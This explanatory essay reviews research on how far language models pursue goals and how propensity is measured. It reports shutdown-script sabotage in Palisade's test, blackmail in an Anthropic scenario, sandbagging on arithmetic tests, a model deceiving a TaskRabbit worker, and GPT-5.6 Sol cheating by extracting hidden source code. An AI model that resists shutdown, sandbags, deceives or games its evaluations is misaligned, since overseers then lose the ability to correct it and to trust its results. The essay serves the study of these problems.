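In a staged scenario, testers write a situation in which a harmful act would help the model complete its task. The non-profit Palisade Research built one in which a model solves a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, the model learns that its next request will trigger a shutdown. Palisade found that o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when its instructions had told it to allow the shutdown. This looked like evidence of a drive to survive.

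Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested the simpler explanation that the model had two conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority. In a close copy of the scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the shutdown by immediately asking for the next problem in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The researchers counted every other response as non-compliance, including saving its work or handing in its answers early, so the other 93% isn't a sabotage rate.

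Warning Gemini in advance that it must comply raised the figure to 84%. In the remaining runs, Gemini sometimes tried to rename or disable the shutdown script. Its reasoning in these runs always mentioned completing the task or not losing its progress, and in 89% of them it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

The researchers then stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over all other instructions, and that the model should keep asking for problems. Compliance rose to 100%. It stayed there when they added that the machine would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one, which should have provoked a survival drive if anything did. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the same instructions, in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. (A thousand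 runs without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.)

Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. DeepMind's researchers accept that the models might have a mild preference for survival, but argue that this scenario is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference. They see the behaviour as evidence of accident risk.

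In the discussion of the post, one commenter replies that this misses the point of instrumental convergence. If a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its maths, it is doing what the theory predicts for almost any goal. Compliance with clearer instructions only shows that, for now, the model puts following them above finishing the task. Every other unwanted action that serves the model's goal would need its own instruction. A defender of the study answers that it matters greatly whether the goal comes from the prompt or stays with the model across contexts. If it comes from the prompt, people can add a rule that allowing shutdown always takes priority.

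Both sides accept that the models were pursuing the task, so they mostly disagree about what the models' goals were. The commenter is right that a borrowed goal can also lead to resistance, but the reanalysis still undermines the original claim that a high rate of resistance showed the models valued survival. A rate of zero also doesn't show that the models had stopped being goal-directed, because obeying a clear order of priorities in all 1,000 runs is a sign of pursuing a goal.

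### Lessons from ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, often makes inferences of this kind. It compares the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and observers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, and that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

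"Lessons from a Chimp" criticizes the scheming literature for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in language that assumes beliefs and desires. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. One study reported how often models cheated at chess by hacking the game, but its definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

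Summerfield and colleagues argue that many results from staged scenarios seem alarming because of the story around the behaviour. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. Nobody would worry if the model wavered between the two. Many of the alarming results have the same structure, they argue, with shutdown or sabotage in place of the desserts. They also discuss a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair. The scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach the goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would do this in other situations.

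Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that a single example is enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and we can tell which only by seeing whether the player does it repeatedly. This seems right about propensity, though a single example can still prove that a model is able to do something.

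Another objection is that potentially catastrophic behaviour justifies a lower standard of evidence. The reply is that researchers should assess the evidence without bias and then decide how to respond. This allows precautions based on weak evidence, as long as nobody describes that evidence as strong.

They are less convincing on whether a model's ability to scheme matters if it schemes only when told to. They grant that this creates some risk, but consider it a different order of risk because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring about loss of control but not about misuse, since a criminal could also instruct the model to scheme.

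### Telling a goal from a habit

Measuring how often a model shows a behavior isn't enough to establish that it is pursuing a goal. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that agrees with 90% of its users' mistakes might be seeking their approval, or training might have made "You're right!" a common way to begin an answer. *Stated Values, Revealed Habits* recommends thinking of propensities in general as habits, because words such as "preferences" and "values" can mislead.

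To find out which explanation is right, testers could change what earns approval. If a user says, "I'll be delighted if you catch my mistakes", a chatbot that seeks approval should start correcting the user, while one with a habit of agreeing will probably keep agreeing. Testers could also block the usual way of agreeing by allowing only numerical answers. The approval-seeking chatbot should then repeat the user's wrong number, but a habit of opening with "You're right!" might not affect the number.

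The same approach works for more serious behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* discusses an AI system that deletes messages suggesting that people restrict it. The table shows what we would expect under each of four explanations.

| Reason for deleting the messages | Remove the threat | Make deletion impossible | Keep the incentives but tell a duller story | Clarify that it must keep all messages |
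|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the goal of avoiding restrictions | Stops | Tries another way to avoid them | Continues | Continues if the goal outweighs the instruction |
| It has a habit of deleting such messages | Continues | Gives up | Continues if the messages look similar | May continue |
| It is playing a rogue AI | Continues if the story still suggests it | Tries another way if the story suggests one | Stops | May stop |
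| It misread a request to tidy the inbox | Continues | Tries another way to tidy up | Continues | Stops |

No single column separates all four. For instance, role-play and a goal can produce the same behaviour when the usual route is blocked. Researchers therefore need several tests. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. It recommends reading a model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then changing the environment to test them. Using this method, the paper concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because of a general disposition towards less effort. It also finds that cheating to obtain a reward was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones, so the same kind of behaviour can have different causes in different models.

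Some causes don't fit any row of the table. *Why Did My Model Do That?* traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to consistency with its supposed earlier behaviour, which the experimenters had made up.

It can also be hard to change only one thing at a time. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, studied a sandbagging test in which a document says that models scoring above 50% in arithmetic will not be deployed and will have knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, although it could get nearly everything right. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the testers wanted a low score. After the researchers revised the prompt and the document to make the users' intentions clearer, the rate fell to 4.2%, and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explained the sandbagging. (The conclusion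 is less secure for o3, because outside researchers can't read its full reasoning.)

But the version of the document that produced the 4.2% also moved the consequences to a list of changes at the bottom, with a note that the section had been removed so that models wouldn't see it. R1 might have scored higher because it understood the users better, or because the threat was less noticeable. A cleaner test would clarify what the users want without moving the threat.

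UK AISI applied this kind of test on a large scale, partly answering Summerfield and colleagues' demand for controls. It ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in 11 environments, randomly switching 12 features on and off. Six features, such as whether people were monitoring the model or threatening its continued operation, were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

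Strategic features explained about half of the changes in unsanctioned behaviour. UK AISI takes this as support for the view that earlier alarming examples were partly genuine misalignment, but acknowledges that other features might have produced a different split. The two most influential strategic features were a conflict between the AI's aims and those of its operators, and an explicit goal such as "global coordination". Each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. Because testers supplied the explicit goal, its effect is better evidence that models pursue assigned goals in unsanctioned ways than that they have goals of their own.

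### How well does the rate track goal-directedness?

A good proxy has to measure the intended property, rise and fall with it, and keep doing so outside the test. Propensity evaluations have trouble meeting each of these requirements.

Suppose an agent in PropensityBench chose between the safe tool and the harmful one by tossing a coin. The safe tool never completes the task, so the agent would keep tossing, and its chance of avoiding the harmful tool ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024. It would score almost 100%, where 100% is the worst possible score, without pursuing any goal. Its goal-directedness would be zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

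Suppose an office assistant's overriding goal is to make its employer spend more on cloud computing. It promotes this spending in every report and budget it writes, using true statements and good arguments. It never lies, sabotages anything or resists shutdown, so it would score zero on a benchmark that tests for those behaviors. A benchmark could also test for promoting cloud computing, but only if somebody had already thought of that goal.

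The rate can also change while the model stays the same. Researchers cut Gemini's non-compliance from 93% to zero by editing its instructions. Rates might still rise with goal-directedness from one model to the next, but checking this requires measuring both in the same models. General ability can't stand in for goal-directedness here, since Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' propensity scores and their general ability ratings.

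The rate of misbehaviour in a test helps predict incidents in real work only if we know how often the tested situation arises there. A model that misbehaves 40% of the time in a situation that occurs once in a million jobs would cause fewer incidents (0.4 per million jobs) than one that misbehaves 0.1% of the time in a situation that occurs once in a hundred jobs (10 per million). Researchers usually design test scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so the scenarios don't show how common such situations are. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently in real work.

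How much a rate changes when testers alter the incentive is a better guide to goal-directedness than the rate itself. The coin-tosser would not respond to any incentive, while the office assistant would start recommending cheaper options if they led to more spending on cloud computing later. But testers have to guess which incentive matters, and a response to it can still have several explanations. UK AISI gives the example of models deleting more messages when there is a conflict of goals. The models might be pursuing their own goals, or the conflict might only draw their attention to the chance to delete something. These explanations would lead to different predictions about untested situations.

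## How goal-directed are language models when it is tested directly?

When testers assign a model a goal, they don't have to guess what it is pursuing and can measure how fully and steadily it pursues that goal. Several research groups have done this since 2025. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025, so the results don't cover today's best models.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

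In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their capability-conditioned score compares a model's performance with the best its abilities allow. Each model worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and acted by writing commands such as "measure a" or "stack a on b". A single measurement was typically off by 10% of the block's height, or about 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. The researchers told the models that repeating measurements would help, and averaging 16 of them reduces the typical error for that block to about 0.2 cm.

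In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest possible tower with them. To estimate how well it could do, researchers separately asked it to work out the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations that added errors of this size to the real heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If the model's own towers were shorter than the simulated ones, it had measured less carefully than it could.

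Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and inserted passages from Wikipedia just as often. In the hardest version, the model also wasn't told the heights. Each model did 30 runs of every task with each number of blocks.

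Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance.

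The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. No model planned and built the two towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. The GPT-4 models built towers that the researchers had specified almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan, so they received lower scores.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two tests of persistence gave similar rankings, except for some of the Gemini models. One counted how many times a model measured a single block, and the other recorded whether it rebuilt a tower that had fallen down. This suggests that goal-directedness towards an assigned goal is a fairly stable trait of a model, at least in tasks with blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before treating this as established.

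Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could have done, so the lack of encouragement in the original prompt can't fully explain the shortfall.

Some design choices may have made the weaker models look more goal-directed than they are. The researchers left out runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, and a model that drifts from its task is presumably not very goal-directed. Weaker models also sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, which can be mistaken for diligence. A more serious gap is that the study doesn't cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers tried some, but these models often made up the results of their own actions.

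### What a model represents while it acts

When a model makes a bad move, it may not be aiming at the goal, or it may be wrong about where the goal is. To tell these apart, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI that anyone can download. The model saw a complete map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The main test had 3,000 runs, with ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ten runs per grid.

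On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids, and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A model that merely had a habit of moving right would have done worse on some of these versions, so the result is modest evidence that the model was responding to the goal.

The model sometimes went after a key it didn't need. In one grid, it had to use a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal, and it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards it, although it nearly always reached the goal. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't fully suppress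 this association.

They also built a grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but with only about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be chance. Picking up the key took very little extra effort in either grid. Testing whether the model would still go for the key if that took ten extra moves would help distinguish a weak habit, which should give way to the assigned goal, from a strong competing goal, which might not.

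The researchers used probes to find out what the model represented. A probe is a small program that learns to read information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Their main probe predicted what was in each square of the grid and was right about 70% of the time. The resulting maps placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often left out walls.

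Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on these decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded one. Many of the mistakes may therefore be sensible moves by a model with a slightly wrong map. This is the main thing the probes add to the behavioural results, since someone who saw only the moves would count all these mistakes as evidence against goal-directedness.

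The evidence has weaknesses. Some mistakes would look correct on a wrong map by chance. In an open area, for example, moving up is correct whenever the goal is above, which is about half the time if the goal's position is random. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded maps did (averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded maps). The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed for uncertainty by considering up to ten likely positions for the model and the goal, but considering more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

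Another probe, meant to decode the model's plan, predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. At best, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, which is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing but less impressive if routes often continue in a straight line. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning, perhaps because the model was by then mainly representing its next step.

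Reading information from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced some of the activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either where the model was reading the grid or just before it gave its answer. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes therefore show that GPT-OSS-20B contains a rough map and some trace of a plan, but not that these steer its choices.

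### Do models fail in the same way each time?

The loss-of-control argument requires an AI system to pursue the wrong goal consistently. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", and pointed out that humans are intelligent but often self-undermining. He later joined Hägele and colleagues, who tested whether models' errors are consistent. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

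error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose answers vary but are correct on average scores 1.

Error-incoherence is easy to interpret when code either passes or fails an automatic check. If the code passes with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total, is p. Over many equally weighted checks, it is the chance that the model would pass a randomly chosen failed check if it tried again. If a model passes one check 80% of the time and always fails another, its error-incoherence is 0.16/1.2,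 or about 0.13.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety, including some about self-preservation. In all these areas, the models made less consistent errors on problems where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

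Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared different runs on the same question. The half with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence than the other half, although accuracy was about the same. Deliberately giving a model more room to reason had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on the difficulty of the task. Larger versions of Qwen3 made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller versions, or more so, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster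 than variance (inconsistent error). The researchers interpret this as the models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

If these patterns continue, a powerful model's failures on long tasks would tend to lead to different outcomes. A thousand copies might cause a thousand different accidents, but without some way of coordinating, they would be unlikely to work towards the same unintended outcome, which would make a takeover less likely.

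### Does variance say anything about goals?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the forum user RobertM, argues that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it would rarely make a mistake, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the small models in the surface experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal, and that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

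The objection about ability applies well beyond that experiment. Someone who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is consistently wrong, but has no goal that the answer serves. Variance can also hide a consistent goal, as with a burglar who picks a different house each night. In the discussion of RobertM's post, one commenter makes a similar point about games in which the best strategy is partly random, so a perfect player would look incoherent.

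One author replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that they had actually studied whether errors are consistent from one sample to the next. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence, and revised it. Another author defended the approach, arguing that developers are working hard to reduce total error but nobody is trying much to change how that error divides into bias and variance, so it is worth measuring how the division changes. The same author expected scheming to show up as bias, because a scheming model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

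Elsewhere in the discussion, RobertM suggested that a deceptive model could look friendly, though "incoherent", as long as anyone was measuring it. This is the most damaging objection, because bias can reveal a wrong goal only if the goal affects the model's answers in the test, and a capable scheming model would have good reason to answer chemistry questions correctly.

Another commenter offered a better defence. Some people expect training to produce a system that is very good at achieving things in general but has the wrong goal. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would usually know which action best serves its goal and have little reason to choose another. Inconsistent failures would therefore be some evidence against this expectation and for what Hägele and colleagues claim. The evidence is weak, though, because the failures in question were wrong answers and faulty code.

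Other readers doubted that the findings meant much even on their own terms. One called the main result trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are random. This doesn't follow, because failing the same pass/fail check more often lowers error-incoherence, from 0.9 for a model that fails 10% of the time to 0.1 for one that fails 90% of the time.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a harder problem with the comparison between runs on the same question. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning could plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one could. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the question itself, whichever model answered it. The correlation could still help predict whether long tasks will go wrong in unpredictable ways, but it would be weaker evidence that long reasoning causes the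 inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure bias only where there was a clear right answer, which limits what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals. They believe that the training for their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias would make up most of the remaining error as models become more capable. Their results are therefore more reassuring about goals that nobody trained a model to have than about goals that a developer rewarded by mistake.

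### Goal drift over long tasks

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, predicts that most of the inconsistency comes from models losing track of important information during long tasks. The post proposes repeating that information just before the model decides. If the mistake disappears, the model had lost track of the goal but still had the ability and inclination to pursue it. This is still a conjecture, but researchers have run experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time.

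In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. During the simulation, the model received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, though none ordered it to switch goals. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to companies suited to the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

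All four models in the study (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted from their goals to some extent. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. With extra software support, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Some of the drift under the plain instructions may have been reasonable, since a human fund manager might also treat a stream of complaints from stakeholders as guidance.

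*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with stronger instructions and ten runs per setting on newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for the first 30 rounds, and another model then continued with the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued GPT-4o mini's drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

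In a harder variant, GPT-4o mini first pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 rounds, then continued for ten more after it should have returned to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten rounds of taking over. Most of the other models put new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the old shares. Menon and colleagues count keeping those shares as drift because the instructions told the models to use the whole budget. This also resembles the behavior of the models that knew they should measure the blocks again but didn't.

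A high drift score can mean that a model has stopped pursuing any goal or that it is steadily pursuing a different one. One experiment helps to distinguish these. Each model maximised profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. But in nearly every run, the models followed one goal or the other perfectly rather than mixing the two. So the models that failed to switch were still strongly goal-directed, but they pursued the wrong goal because their own past behaviour outweighed the new instructions.

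A model's behaviour when a user directly contradicts its goal is a poor guide to its behaviour under gradual pressure. To test whether drift comes from a general weakness in following higher-priority instructions, Menon and colleagues added a user message that directly contradicted the original goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, which also resist drift, kept to the original goal in every run. Qwen3-235B kept to it the next most often, despite drifting badly in other tests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user.

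Drifting less from an assigned goal doesn't always make a model safer. In another simulation, Menon and colleagues told models to put insured patients first in an emergency room, while the deaths of patients in critical condition pressured them to abandon that goal. Many people would prefer a model that drifted in this case. The researchers also warn that agents that hold firmly to their goals may be harder to correct and could pursue a deceptive goal for longer.

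### Where the results agree and conflict

In all of these studies, models pursued an assigned goal much better than chance but imperfectly. Several models also identified the right action without taking it, so it is risky to judge a model's goal-directedness by what it writes about its goal.

The studies seem to disagree about whether goal-directedness is a stable trait. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked similarly across tasks, whereas Menon and colleagues found that the same model could keep its goal in one setting and be easily swayed from it in another. This may be partly because Everitt's block tasks all used the same environment and put no pressure on the model to adopt another goal. A model could be consistent in how fully it works towards a goal without being consistent in whether it keeps that goal.

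The results also give different impressions of progress. Newer models drift less, but larger ones don't reliably make more consistent errors. These findings are compatible, because a model can fail less often while its remaining failures become more random. Models that reason resisted inherited drift better than models that don't, while Hägele and colleagues found more scatter in the runs where a given model reasoned for longer than usual. These findings can also both be true, because the first compares different models and the second compares runs of the same model.

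The studies differ most in what their numbers mean. The table applies the definitions to three imaginary agents.

| Measure | Acts at random | Reliably does the opposite of what it should | Has another goal but does the assigned task perfectly when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues: share of ability used | 0 | Below 0 | 1 |
| Arghal and colleagues: share of moves that are optimal | Roughly 25–50% | 0% | 100% |
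| Hägele and colleagues: error-incoherence on a pass/fail check | 0.5, if it passes half the time | 0 | Undefined, as it makes no errors |
| Menon and colleagues: drift score | About 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last agent gets an ideal score in every case where it is scored. These measures show how well a model pursues the goal it was given, but they can't detect a goal that doesn't affect the test results.

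### How far can behaviour reveal a goal?

Inferring an unknown goal from behaviour is harder than checking progress towards a known one. According to Arghal and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that behavioural methods of measuring goal-directedness run into problems when the goal is underspecified or coarse, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents are involved. For example, an investment fund manager who buys shares in a solar company might be after profit, low emissions or a good reputation. If the shares do badly, the manager may not care about profit or may have misjudged the odds. And if five managers vote on every purchase, you can't tell from the portfolio what any one of them wanted.

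Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved mathematical limits on what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour. According to Arghal and colleagues, one limit comes from differences between the world and the agent's internal model of it. For example, a delivery robot might take a long detour because its map wrongly shows a bridge as closed. An observer who assumes the map is correct might conclude that the robot has some reason to visit the places along the detour.

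The other limit comes from situations unlike those in which the observer watched the agent. A known example is a video-game agent that was supposed to collect a coin but had learned to travel to the right. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, both goals produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell which one the agent has unless someone moves the coin.

Moving the coin is an experiment, which can reveal more than observation alone. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result that an observer who can redesign the environment can in principle identify an agent's goal. But the result assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and language models don't satisfy these conditions. Most of the models in the block world didn't make full use of their abilities, and GPT-OSS-20B made mistakes even when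 given the whole map. The fund managers acted differently because of what an earlier model had done. An observer who assumed that these agents were optimal would have to invent goals to explain their mistakes.

Probes could help with the first of Bellot and colleagues' limits by showing how an agent represents the world. If the robot's map shows the bridge as closed, its detour can be explained without a strange goal. But the probes in the grid study decoded a map of the surroundings and a few upcoming moves towards a goal that the researchers had chosen. Finding a goal that nobody had assigned would be much harder, because the researchers wouldn't know what to train the probe to look for.

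## Can capability and propensity be measured separately?

A model succeeds in a test only if it is both able and willing to do the task. Suppose a model makes a real effort in 50% of runs and succeeds in 80% of those. Its score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, the same as for a model that always makes a real effort but succeeds only 40% of the time. More runs would make the estimate of the score more precise but wouldn't distinguish between the two models.

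Differences in capability can also distort propensity evaluations. Suppose a model tries to deceive its user in half of all runs, but only one attempt in ten produces a believable lie. A grader who counts believable lies will find them in 5% of runs and may report that the model is 95% honest. If the next version tries to deceive just as often but lies believably in nine attempts out of ten, the rate will rise to 45%, and the model will seem less honest even though only its skill at lying has changed.

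Testers can separate capability from propensity only by holding one fixed or making an assumption about it. Both approaches work in some cases, but less well on models that detect when they are being tested.

### How willingness gets into a capability score

Elicitation is partly an attempt to make a model fully willing, so that only its ability limits the score. The most obvious obstacle is refusal, which Kapoor and colleagues list alongside CAPTCHAs and broken infrastructure as reasons an agent can fail that are unrelated to the ability being tested. Developers can get around refusals by testing a version of the model with less safety training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company used such a "helpful-only" version to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign.

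A model may also agree to do a task and then do it badly. Everitt's block-stacking models took too few measurements, which looks like slacking. Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the model underperforms deliberately. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic considers two broad reasons for sandbagging in its 2026 Risk Report. A model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing its monitoring. A person could also instruct a model to sandbag.

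Sandbagging is a propensity, but it shows up as a low capability score. If a model could solve 80% of problems but deliberately fails a quarter of those it could solve, it scores 60%. Scoring the best of many attempts at each problem would show what the model can do if it decides separately on each attempt whether to fail. If it always fails the same problems, they will look like problems it can't solve.

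Willingness can also raise a capability score. The agent that published an iPhone app for Kapoor and colleagues made up a phone number for Apple's review process. An equally skilled but more scrupulous agent might have stopped to ask for a real number, and anyone counting human interventions would have judged it less capable.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

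The estimate depended enormously on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 11.3 hours is about a day and a half. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capability. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR thinks its tasks give reliable results. The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

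A small example shows why choosing a better rule wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves five honestly, cheats on four and fails one honestly. The three rules give success rates of 50% (cheating is failure), 83% (five out of the remaining six) and 90% (cheating is success). Which one is right depends on what would have happened in the four attempts if cheating had been impossible:

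- If the model cheated because it couldn't solve those tasks, it would have failed all four, and 50% is right.
- If it cheated to save effort on tasks it could easily have solved, 90% is right.
- If it cheated regardless of difficulty, it would probably have solved those tasks about as often as the others, and 83% is roughly right.

The test results are identical in all three cases. Whichever rule the testers choose, they assume something about why the model cheats, which is a question about its propensities. The assumption behind leaving out attempts with cheating seems especially doubtful, because a model may well cheat more when a task is hard. The remaining attempts would then be on easier tasks than average and would overstate the model's capability.

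The choice of rule also affects what the test shows about optimization power, because measuring it requires a preference ordering over outcomes. Sol's cheating moved the outcome as far up the ordering as an honest solution would have if we rank by test score, but it may have achieved nothing if we rank by whether the task was done as specified. Exploiting a test environment takes skill that could matter a lot in a loss-of-control scenario, but it isn't the skill the task was supposed to measure.

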